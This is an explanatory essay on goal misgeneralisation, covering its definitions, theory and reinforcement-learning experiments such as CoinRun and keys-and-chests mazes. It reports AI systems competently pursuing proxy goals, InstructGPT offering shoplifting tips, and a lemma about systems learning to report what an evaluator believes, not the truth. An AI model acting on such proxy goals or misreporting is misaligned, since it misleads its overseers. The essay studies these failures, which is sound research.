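# How Values Learned in One Environment Go Wrong in Another: Goal Misgeneralisation in Humans and AI Systems

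## What it means for a learned goal to fail in a new environment

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of learning in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers coined the term for software that learns from experience. People can fail in the same way, because they also learn goals in one environment and carry them into another.

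A woman who grows up in a town where people keep their promises may learn to trade on a handshake, which works because her neighbours pay what they owe. If she moves to a port full of cheats and keeps trading this way, she will still be good at judging goods and prices. She will find the best cargoes and bargain the price down, then hand her money to people who vanish with it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar failure in a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

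The honest town and the coin in its usual place belong to the *training distribution*, the situations in which an agent learned and how often each occurred. The port and the moved coin are *out of distribution*, meaning that such situations were absent from training or very rare in it. Judging whether a learned goal has gone wrong also requires a *reference objective*, the standard to compare it against. For the program, this is the goal its designers intended, getting the coin. For the trader, we can take it to be her own prosperity, though the story allows other choices. Each acquired a *proxy goal*, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the reference objective in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Running to the right-hand end is a proxy for getting the coin, and dealing on trust is a proxy for prospering.

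The trader may instead have a perfectly good goal and a false belief about her partners. Her conduct after the first few losses would help to show whether this is so, because if the problem is only a false belief, she should correct it once she knows that her partners are cheats.

### Three failures that look alike

An agent can also do badly in new surroundings for other reasons. The simplest is *capability failure*, in which the agent loses its skill out of distribution and so pursues nothing effectively. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that could navigate a simulated landscape to a set of coloured spheres. With its view turned upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The trader would be in the same position in a port where she could not speak the language and so made no bargains, good or bad.

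*Reward misspecification* occurs when the training signal itself rewards unwanted behaviour. Suppose the designers of the coin game had wanted the program to collect coins but had given it points for every step to the right. The program would still run to the right-hand end, but it would be doing what its training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation by the agent's score. An agent with a misspecified reward scores highly while doing something unwanted, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

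Shah and colleagues make the same point using three objectives taken from earlier work by Ortega and others. The "wishes" are the objective the designers have in mind, the "blueprint" is the one they build into the training, and the "behaviour" is the one that best describes what the system then does. The designers have misspecified the reward if the blueprint differs from the wishes, and the goal has misgeneralised if the blueprint is sound but the behaviour differs from it. In that second case, all the feedback was correct, but there was too little of it to rule out every goal except the intended one.

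*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent whose training rewarded the right behaviour competently pursues a goal other than the reference objective out of distribution. The competence makes it worrying. An agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but one that keeps them can, as Langosco and colleagues observe, steer itself into arbitrarily bad states. The trader's talent for bargaining doesn't protect her in the port, because it gets her into larger deals with worse people.

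### A definition, and how to apply it

Langosco and colleagues define the failure for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system, called the agent, learns to choose actions that bring it reward. A reward function *R* assigns a number to each step, based on the agent's state, its action and the state that follows. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns a high total. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, after some aspect of the environment changes, the agent earns little reward because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a different reward, *R′*. They call *R* the intended objective and *R′* the behavioural objective.

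*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy case that fits the definition. An agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. Let *R* be 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and let *R′* be 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. The two functions give the same number in every training maze, so a perfect training record is equally good evidence for either. A maze with blue doors and scattered red objects is a *distinguishing situation*, one in which pursuing the proxy goal does badly by the reference objective. An agent that makes its way efficiently to a red object there has kept its skill at mazes and shown that its behavioural objective was *R′*.

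The word "appears" carries a good deal of weight here. Hubinger and colleagues note that one can ascribe a behavioural objective to anything at all, bricks and bottle caps included, if one allows objectives as empty as "behave like a bottle cap". Some test must therefore decide when talk of a goal tells us anything. Langosco and colleagues borrow one from Orseau and others, which compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. On one explanation the path comes from an *agent*, something that pursues one of many possible goals. On the other it comes from a *device*, something that follows a fixed rule and aims at nothing. The probability of the path under the agent explanation is a weighted sum over the candidate goals:

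P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | *R*) × P(*R*)

Here P(*R*) is the weight each goal has before anyone sees the path. A similar sum over fixed rules gives P(path | device). The policy has misgeneralised its goal if reward in the new environment is low and P(path | agent) is, on average, larger than P(path | device). Bayes' rule then gives the goals the agent is most likely to be pursuing.

The test worked as it should on a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that kept going to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 to a policy that had memorised one route and did badly when its starting square changed. But Langosco and colleagues concede that useful weights are hard to define and that the sums soon become intractable in larger worlds. So for most systems of interest, and certainly for people, the judgement that something is pursuing a goal remains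 informal.

Shah and colleagues give a wider definition, which covers any learning system, whether or not it represents a goal internally or desires anything. It also requires that the agent be *able* to achieve the intended goal in the new environment. They count a system as able to do a task if tuning it to do the task well would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. This condition is sensible and also applies to people. If a short briefing on local swindles would make the trader a prudent dealer, she has the ability and is using it for the wrong end. If she could not learn to check a partner's credit even after years of trying, her problem is closer to incapacity.

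Not everyone accepts that the distinction between skills and goals is real. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed measuring how well a system holds up in new situations on two axes, its capabilities and its alignment with the intended objective. He warned that a system robust only in its capabilities may be worse than one robust in neither. Readers of the post asked whether any failure of capability could equally count as a failure of objective, since a program that mislabels a picture has failed at the objective of labelling pictures accurately. One commenter answered with the example of a robot that plans by searching through possible movements and does badly on new terrain because its search is too weak. One could always invent some odd goal that the robot's stumbling serves perfectly, but "it cannot plan here" is the better explanation. That seems right, though the distinction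 can't be made much more precise than this.

### The shoplifting advice

Goal misgeneralisation can be just as hard to distinguish from reward misspecification, even when the behaviour is clear. InstructGPT is a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed tips, including switching bar codes and befriending an employee. Shah and colleagues list this as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation. They speculate that the model saw few harmful questions in training. On innocuous questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same reply, so the model may have learned the simpler goal.

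However, Shah and colleagues also report that the model's raters were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Those raters might therefore have preferred the shoplifting guide to a refusal. The model would then have learned just what its training taught, and the fault would lie in the instructions. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, but one of InstructGPT's authors, whom they asked, guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, with some raters favouring the harmful answer and others marking it down.

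More facts about the model's behaviour would not settle which kind of failure this is, because that depends on how the raters would have judged a polite refusal to the same question. If they would reliably have preferred the refusal, this is goal misgeneralisation, and if they would reliably have preferred the tips, it is misspecification. If the raters would have split, there may be no clear answer. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests asking whether the misbehaviour came mainly from incorrect rewards in training or from the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on one of several solutions that fit its experience equally well. That question is useful, but it has no clear answer when both contributed. Similarly, a boy whose parents preach honesty but laugh when he cheats at cards may grow into a swindler without anyone being able to say whether he misunderstood what his parents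 taught him or learned what their laughter rewarded.

### Whose standard applies to a person

InstructGPT had designers who wrote down what they wanted, but an environment has no intentions. Nobody designed the honest town to make the trader prosperous, or to make her anything else, so a claim that her goals "misgeneralised" is incomplete until the speaker names the reference objective. There are three obvious candidates.

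One standard is reproductive success, which is clear, but hardly anyone wants to live by it. Hubinger and colleagues observe that evolution selects, to a first approximation, for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an organism and its relatives in passing on their genes. But humans rarely care how common their genes are. Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a possible example of behaviour that serves a person's own objectives but does very poorly on genetic fitness. They also say that they do not expect the analogy with evolution to survive intense scrutiny.

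The aims of parents and institutions come closer to the case of an AI developer, because parents and institutions intend a result and use praise and punishment to bring it about. But parents disagree with each other and with schools and armies, and what any of them rewards from day to day may be a poor match for what they say they want. A claim that a person's learned goal has failed therefore has to specify whose aims it means.

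Another standard is the person's own interests, which most of us would use in the trader's case. It is hard to apply because the upbringing we are judging also helped form those interests. If she deals on trust only because it is profitable, her losses in the port show that she was pursuing a proxy goal. But if she has come to value keeping her word for its own sake, she may be content to accept the same losses. A narrower standard, such as her income or physical safety, is safer.

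The same act can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. A musician who decides not to have children so that she can compose fails by the standard of reproductive success. She may still serve her own interests very well and delight the conservatory that trained her, while disappointing the parents who paid for her lessons because they hoped for generations of musicians. The trader's handshakes cost her money, but they may be exactly what her parents hoped for.

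A goal can misgeneralise without being morally bad. Suppose an army teaches a recruit to protect the people in his charge, who during training are always his comrades. Later he has charge of prisoners whom his commanders want treated roughly, and he protects them too. His goal has misgeneralised relative to what his commanders intended, though most people would think better of him for protecting the prisoners.

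This strengthens an objection that critics have made to the word "misgeneralisation". Any finite experience is compatible with many generalisations, and nothing in the experience marks one of them as the natural one. The word suggests that there was a correct generalisation and that something interfered with it. Some critics add that a primate that invents condoms has not misapplied the concept of genetic fitness, since it never had that concept.

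The usual reply is that the word is relative to a stated objective. A programmer whose code does something she did not want can say that it did the wrong thing without assuming any standard beyond what she wanted. Likewise, the definition of Langosco and colleagues mentions *R* explicitly and concerns what behaviour appears to optimise, so the primate's lack of a concept is irrelevant. This reply justifies using the word, but it does not answer the substance of the objection, which is that a learner has no tendency to extend its training as its designers or parents would wish merely because they would wish it. Anyone who expects that outcome needs to give an argument for it.

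### Where the name comes from

The idea is older than the term "goal misgeneralisation". LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar thought to a message that Wei Dai posted to an online discussion in 2003. The "daemons" are optimisers that arise when another process optimises hard enough, as natural selection produced humans who pursue their own ends. An article under that name appeared on the website Arbital, "probably in 2016". Langosco and colleagues, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, date public discussion of the problem and of the comparison with evolution to 2016 at the latest.

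Hubinger and colleagues thought the term "daemons" too anthropomorphic and replaced it with *mesa-optimisers*, meaning learned models that themselves search for whatever scores well on some internal objective. They called such a model *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not robustly beyond it. Both terms apply only to models that search internally, but Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues later stressed that a goal can misgeneralise without such a search.

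The term "objective robustness failure" did not require that assumption. Hubinger used it in 2020, and *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, applied it to agents that keep their capabilities out of distribution but pursue the wrong objective. To avoid confusion with reward misspecification, Langosco and colleagues then replaced it with "goal misgeneralisation", which Rohin Shah had proposed.

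The rival terms "outer" and "inner" misalignment are still in use, and disagreement over their meaning shows why the change was worth making. Shah and colleagues equate outer misalignment with misspecification and inner misalignment with goal misgeneralisation. *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* instead classes every failure to generalise from training to deployment as outer, provided that the training process itself optimised successfully. Under this definition, with evolutionary fitness as the objective, birth control is an outer failure and masturbation is an inner one.

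## Why success in training does not settle which goal was learned

As in the maze with red doors, an agent can do perfectly in training and still leave open which goal it has acquired. Philosophers call this kind of difficulty *underdetermination*: the evidence fits two hypotheses equally well and so cannot favour either. Let A and B be two goals that an agent might have, and let the record be everything it did in training. Bayes' rule gives

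P(A | record) / P(B | record) = [P(record | A) / P(record | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If agents with goal A and goal B would behave identically in training, then P(record | A) / P(record | B) equals 1, and the training record leaves the odds of A against B unchanged. More training of the same kind does not help distinguish them, since it only multiplies the odds by 1 again.

### One game, two goals

We can quantify this with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in the study of cooperation. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. After each round the game continues with probability 7/8, so it lasts eight rounds on average.

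Suppose an agent learns by playing against partners who cooperate until it defects, and who then defect for the rest of the game. The game has the same chance of continuing after every round, so at the start of any round, an average of eight rounds remain, including that one. If the agent keeps cooperating, it earns 3 points in each round, or 24 on average. If it defects from then on, it earns 5 points in the first of those rounds and 1 point in each of the remaining seven, or 12 on average. Defecting therefore halves the points the agent can expect from the rest of the game, whether it starts in the opening round or later.

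An agent whose goal is "maximise my payoff" will therefore cooperate in every round. An agent whose goal is "be kind to anyone who has not cheated me" will too, because these partners never cheat first. We treat the agent's own payoff as the reference objective, which makes kindness the proxy goal.

The two goals produce the same behaviour only while the agent plays well. Suppose it defects once by accident. Its partner will defect from the next round on, but has not yet cheated when that round begins, so the kind agent cooperates and gets 0. The payoff-maximiser defects in that round because its partner will, and gets 1. Skilled agents rarely make such mistakes, so training that makes an agent better at the game also removes this evidence about which goal it has learned.

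### Working back from behaviour to a goal

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem, observed that infinitely many reward functions may fit any behaviour seen in a single environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much of this ambiguity matters.

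Some ambiguity about which reward function an agent has learned does not matter. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant to the reward of every state, leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. An agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 has the same goal as one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the dilemma, we could pay the players in cents instead of dollars, or give each of them two extra points per round whatever they did, without changing which strategy is best. Neither player controls how long the game lasts, so the extra points add the same expected amount to every strategy. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability and argue that we should ignore it because the different reward functions describe the same incentives.

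Amin and Singh put the indifferent agent in the same category. An agent that gets the same reward whatever happens can behave in any way, so it might by chance act exactly like an agent that maximises a payoff. No series of experiments can rule this out. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to identify goals only for agents that have some preference, which seems reasonable.

They call the ambiguity that matters *experimental* unidentifiability. It arises when the goals really differ but lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the agent is observed. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square labelled *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, somewhat less and pass through *y* when that adds no steps. Both explanations predict the same paths in that maze. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new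 route shows that it values *y* too. In another maze, it goes to *y* instead of *x* if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, from which the experimenter learns something about how much it values each.

Kindness and payoff differ in the same way as the two explanations of the maze. An agent pursuing kindness would make a different move against a stranger who is about to defect than an agent pursuing payoff, so the two goals are not the same quantity in different units.

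An experimenter who has complete freedom to rearrange the environment can remove experimental ambiguity with fairly few environments. Amin and Singh's method offers the agent choices between pairs of states until it has found the best and the worst. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds to find the point at which the agent would switch. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision wanted. Inference from a single environment is much less accurate. Amin and Singh tested this in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried many combinations of maze and inference setting, and the best of those that used one maze still misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points.

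*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which also proposes several tasks as the remedy, points out that earlier work mostly aimed to imitate an agent in the environment where it had been observed. Ambiguity about the agent's goal is harmless for that purpose, which may explain why researchers used single environments for so long. We can copy a taxi driver's route without knowing why the driver chose it, but if the road closes, we need to know the reason to work out which route the driver would take instead.

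Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. Let *f*(*R*) stand for the data that a reward function *R* gives rise to, and let *g*(*R*) stand for whatever we want to work out from the reward function. The ambiguity in the data is harmless if, for any two reward functions,

*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂)

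Payoff and kindness pass the test when *f* and *g* both concern behaviour in the training games, but fail it when *g* concerns behaviour towards strangers. The same ambiguity can therefore be harmless for one use and serious for another.

Skalse and colleagues also describe changes to a reward function that can go undetected. *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*, where Φ gives each state some value and γ is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. The agent gains the value of each state it enters and loses the value of each state it leaves, so over a whole run the additions cancel except for an amount fixed by where it started. Earlier work had proved that this never alters the best behaviour in any environment. *S′-redistribution* can alter the best behaviour when the environment changes. It shifts reward among the possible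 results of an action while keeping the average the same, and it allows any change to the reward for events that cannot happen. The training games contain no single encounters with defectors, so a reward function can fit the agent's behaviour there perfectly whatever reward it assigns to such encounters.

An agent's mistakes give more evidence about its goal, but they do not settle which goal it learned. Researchers often model an imperfect agent as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that it sometimes errs but chooses an action more often the better the action is. Its errors therefore show how strongly it prefers one thing to another. But according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution can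 change the reward for events that are impossible in the training environment, so the agent's behaviour there cannot show how it values those events.

In all this work an observer is trying to learn an agent's goal. When designers train an AI system, they already have a reward function and need to know what goal the agent will learn from it. Langosco and colleagues argue that a similar problem arises whenever some feature of the environment is correlated with reward in training but not elsewhere. The two problems have the same cause. If a kind agent and a payoff-maximiser earn the same reward in every training game, nothing in the rewards would lead training to change one into the other.

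### When a few training cases tell the goals apart

Training environments usually include a few situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a model to examine whether a few such situations are enough for a system to learn the intended goal.

In the paper's setup, an agent faces many possible situations, called levels. It follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and its *return* in a situation is the total discounted reward it can expect there. Let *R* be the true goal and *R′* the proxy. A situation is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best by *R′* is also best by *R*. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best by *R′* falls short of the best possible return on *R* by more than *C*. A share α of situations in training and a larger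 share β of situations after training are C-distinguishing. The rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Suppose we add to the dilemma some single-round games against partners who always defect, and the agent knows which kind of game it is in. In these games, a kind agent earns 0 and a defecting agent earns 1. If 2% of games are of this kind, the best possible average is 0.98 × 24 + 0.02 × 1, or 23.54 points per game. A kind agent averages 23.52, which is less than a tenth of one per cent below the best. If the agent then moves somewhere with 90% single-round games, the best possible average is 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 1, or 3.3 points. The kind agent now averages 2.4, more than a quarter below the best. It plays as it always did, but in most of its games its goal is now a poor one by our standard.

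Would training have corrected a shortfall of 0.02 in 23.54? Real training stops at a policy that is good enough, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent this with an error ε: training may end at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 concerns the usual method, which maximises average return over a fixed mix of training situations. Write V_R(π; training) for the average return of a policy π by the true goal in training, and write the other averages in the same way. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π for which

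V_R(π; training) ≥ max V_R(training) − ε

V_R′(π; deployment) = max V_R′(deployment)

V_R(π; deployment) < max V_R(deployment) − βC

So if distinguishing situations make up no more of training than the error allows, training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and loses more than βC as measured by the true goal. The proof constructs such a policy by having it pursue the proxy everywhere. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing situations and at most 1, the whole of the scaled return, in the others, so its total loss in training is at most α and therefore at most ε. If α is zero, the result holds even for perfect optimisation, which is the case of pure underdetermination.

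The condition α ≤ ε is conservative because it allows for a proxy that loses everything in distinguishing situations. Kindness loses much less. If we divide all the payoffs by 24 to fit the scale (and treat 7/8 as a discount on later rounds, which leaves the averages unchanged), kindness loses 1/24 in a single encounter. At a share of 2%, its loss in training is about 0.0008, so it would survive with ε that small even though α is much larger. A low product of failure frequency and loss per failure protects a proxy, so a rare situation can still correct the agent if the stakes are high enough.

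### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to judge a policy by its *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy gets:

G_R(π; Λ) = max V_R(Λ) − V_R(π; Λ)

Here Λ is any mix of situations. The idea, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, is to imagine an adversary who looks at the policy and picks the mix with the greatest regret. Training then seeks the policy that keeps this greatest regret as small as possible. Theorem 2 covers any policy that comes within ε of doing so. If

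max_Λ G_R(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G_R(π′; Λ) + ε

then

V_R(π; deployment) ≥ max V_R(deployment) − ε

The policy loses at most ε after deployment, however common distinguishing situations have become. An agent that can see which situation it is in could in principle do its best in each, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε under any mix of situations the adversary could have picked, including the one it meets after deployment.

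Against the kind agent, the adversary would choose only single encounters with defectors, giving the agent a regret of one point per game. Suppose the error is 0.02 on the scaled returns, or 0.48 points. Training on the average at α = 2% permits kindness, which loses only 0.02 of a point, but training on worst-case regret excludes it, because 1 is more than 0.48. With an error of 0.05, or 1.2 points, training on worst-case regret would permit kindness too. In general, Theorem 2 rules out a loss of more than βC only if ε is no larger than βC, so insufficiently precise optimisation can still permit the proxy goal.

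Regret is a better measure for the adversary to use than the agent's payoff alone, because it compares that payoff with what was possible in each situation. No strategy can earn more than 1 point against a defector, so an agent that tried only to make its worst payoff as high as possible could settle on defecting against everybody. It would be guaranteed 1 point but would forgo 12 in every game with a cooperative partner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this approach permits goal misgeneralisation when some situations offer little to any agent.

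### What the guarantee takes for granted

Theorem 2 applies even if the designers do not know in advance what the proxy is, provided that training can include the distinguishing situations once they are found. If every situation available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the adversary cannot find a distinguishing one. Present methods also search imperfectly for high-regret situations, so they achieve only part of what the theorem guarantees.

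The result also depends on the agent being able to tell which situation it is in. Suppose it must make its first move without knowing whether the other player is a lasting partner or a passing defector. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1 point less than defecting, but against a lasting partner it earns 12 more. Even if 90% of the other players are defectors, cooperating first earns an average of 2.4 points per game, compared with 2.1 for defecting first. A payoff-maximiser would therefore behave just like the kind agent, and nobody could criticise kindness for lowering the payoff.

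Uncertainty of this kind also weakens the regret guarantee. The agent with the lowest worst-case regret now cooperates on its opening move 12 times out of 13, and its expected regret is 12/13 of a point against either sort of partner. If all its partners are defectors, it earns 1/13 of a point per game when it could have earned 1. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a looser bound, equal to ε plus the difference between the lowest worst-case regret and the lowest regret possible in deployment. Here that difference is 12/13. They acknowledge that a large difference undermines the guarantee.

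The hardest assumption to meet is that the reward is correct in the situations that distinguish the possible goals. Somebody has to know the right answer there to reward it. In the prisoner's dilemma, we can read the right answer off the payoff table, but designers often want help from an AI system because they can't check the answer themselves.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about matters hidden from the people who question it. One of their examples is a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether pieces of computer code are correct. Even if every label in training is right, the system might learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies are perfect in training. They differ on code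 with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, where the engineer's labels would be no use.

Friedl and colleagues call the general condition *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment is ambiguous between a training objective *U* and another objective *Ũ* if the two have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. The other objective *diverges substantially* if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for *Ũ* does very badly by *U*. The repeated games were ambiguous between payoff and kindness before we added any defectors, and the two objectives diverge in a world of single encounters with defectors.

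The lemma covers training procedures that may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, such a procedure may output an agent whose goal misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that pursues *Ũ* optimally everywhere. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal by *U* throughout training, so the procedure may output it. Because *Ũ* diverges substantially from *U*, there is a distribution on which the agent acts competently but does very badly by *U*.

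The lemma, applied to honesty, gives the result in the paper's title. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a procedure that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce one that says what the evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues separately treat the case where the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Every optimal agent then says what the evaluator believes because that earned the reward, so the failure is reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralisation.

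For the ambiguous case, Friedl and colleagues show only that it is impossible to be certain of getting an honest agent when feedback depends on behaviour alone and the training procedure has no preference among capable agents. The result does not apply to procedures that do have such a preference, or to feedback that draws on what goes on inside the system.

### Possible is not the same as likely

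The theorems and the lemma show that training permits a bad outcome, but not how probable that outcome is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralisation and do not model inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues list a proxy that is correlated with reward in training as a necessary condition for the failure, but add that their conditions are "by no means sufficient".

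We cannot work out how likely a goal is by counting the goals that training permits. The repeated games are also consistent with "maximise my payoff until my thousandth game, then lose on purpose" and with "be kind to anyone whose name I have heard before", as long as the thousandth game and the unfamiliar name come after training. There are endlessly many such goals, and nearly all of them are absurd. Although training permits them all, we do not expect each of them as much as we expect kindness, because we assume that learners settle on some goals far more readily than on others.

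In the opening formula, those tendencies enter through P(A) / P(B), the odds before we see any training record. When the record favours neither goal, it leaves these odds unchanged, so inductive bias determines which goal is more likely to have been learned. An ambiguous training environment does no harm if that bias favours the intended goal, but success in that environment is not evidence that it does.

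## Which goal an agent picks up: experiments with trained agents

Researchers can measure inductive bias by training agents on a task that two goals fit equally well, then moving them to an environment where the goals require different actions. Langosco and colleagues were the first to show goal misgeneralisation this way in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the agent's actions. They expected a network to learn a proxy when the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features of the environment, or on features that this kind of network learns easily. It may also be *denser*, meaning the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent guidance. Later researchers found that the goals an agent learned earlier also affect which goal it picks up.

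Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play simple video games from pixels alone. A program generated about 100,000 training levels, so the agents could not do well by memorising a route. Without that variety, they would have lost their skill in a new environment, and the result would have been capability failure.

### Coins and cheese

In CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin at the right-hand end. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. "Go right" appears to have been easier to learn than "get the coin", perhaps because an agent can go right without recognising a coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation.

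The coin still had some effect on the agents' behaviour. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it when it was moved, and the trained agents missed it less often. They then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at going for the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further.

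So few levels probably had such a large effect because an agent that runs past a moved coin usually loses all the reward in that level, whereas the kind agent in the prisoner's dilemma lost only one point to each defector.

In another game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner, and when Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese at random places in a region around that corner. This made the corner an imperfect guide, but, somewhat to the researchers' surprise, the mice kept relying on it until the region was quite large. The reason may again be that the mistake loses little reward. A mouse that heads for the corner when the cheese is a few squares away has nearly reached it, so training has little to correct.

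### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. In mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line, it went for the gem in 89% of trials (n = 102). This counts as goal misgeneralisation if its designers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things.

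In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate whether such networks rely more on colour than on shape. Their results suggest a more complicated explanation of the networks' behaviour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed a flaw in the pictures. The software shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The original agent may therefore sometimes have gone for the gem because it could not see the line. They built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares, with pure colours and no dead ends, which cut the training time for one agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They could then train 100 agents in the same way except for the *random seed*, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the levels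 it meets.

Most of these agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred it to the gem. An agent that only matched colours should have treated a green line the same as a red one, since neither is yellow.

The way the agents receive colour explains this. Each picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow has high numbers in both the red and green grids. The network can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either grid. If it uses the green grid, a green line looks just like its goal and a red line does not, and the reverse is true if it uses the red grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave agents a choice between a red line and a green line on a plain background. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in that test accounted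 for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

Nothing in the task favoured either grid, so the choice was arbitrary, and retraining an agent with a new seed could change it. A few agents also developed very unusual preferences. Of 512 agents that learned to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Inductive bias thus determines how likely training is to produce each goal, and any single trained agent is one sample from that distribution. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that nobody can afford to retrain the largest AI models hundreds of times to see what other goals they might have learned.

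### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues' last game suggests how a denser goal can displace the intended one. An agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. It earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest it opens uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key it could find would soon have a use for each one.

The researchers then reversed the proportions. The agents collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. Now and then an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying. A man who grew up poor and keeps saving long after he has more than he can spend makes a similar mistake.

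The proxy in this game is hard to state exactly because the agents sometimes visited chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who used a version of the game in 2025, also found it hard to define and counted the keys each agent carried instead. Their test levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for no purpose. They took these counts to suggest that the agents still had enough skill to pursue the wrong goal.

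### Separating a wrong goal from lost skill

An agent can miss a coin because it is incompetent, so Langosco and colleagues needed a way to recognise competence. In CoinRun, they counted how often an agent died or got stuck separately from how often it reached the end without the coin. They also used the agent-or-device test from the opening section as a more formal check.

According to that test, paths to the correct goal and paths to the goal's old location were equally likely to have been produced by an agent. The test can therefore detect that something is pursuing a goal, but the low reward is needed to show that the goal is wrong.

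The result is also only a modest check on the definition, because Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with simple scripts and did not run the test on the agents that had learned to play the games.

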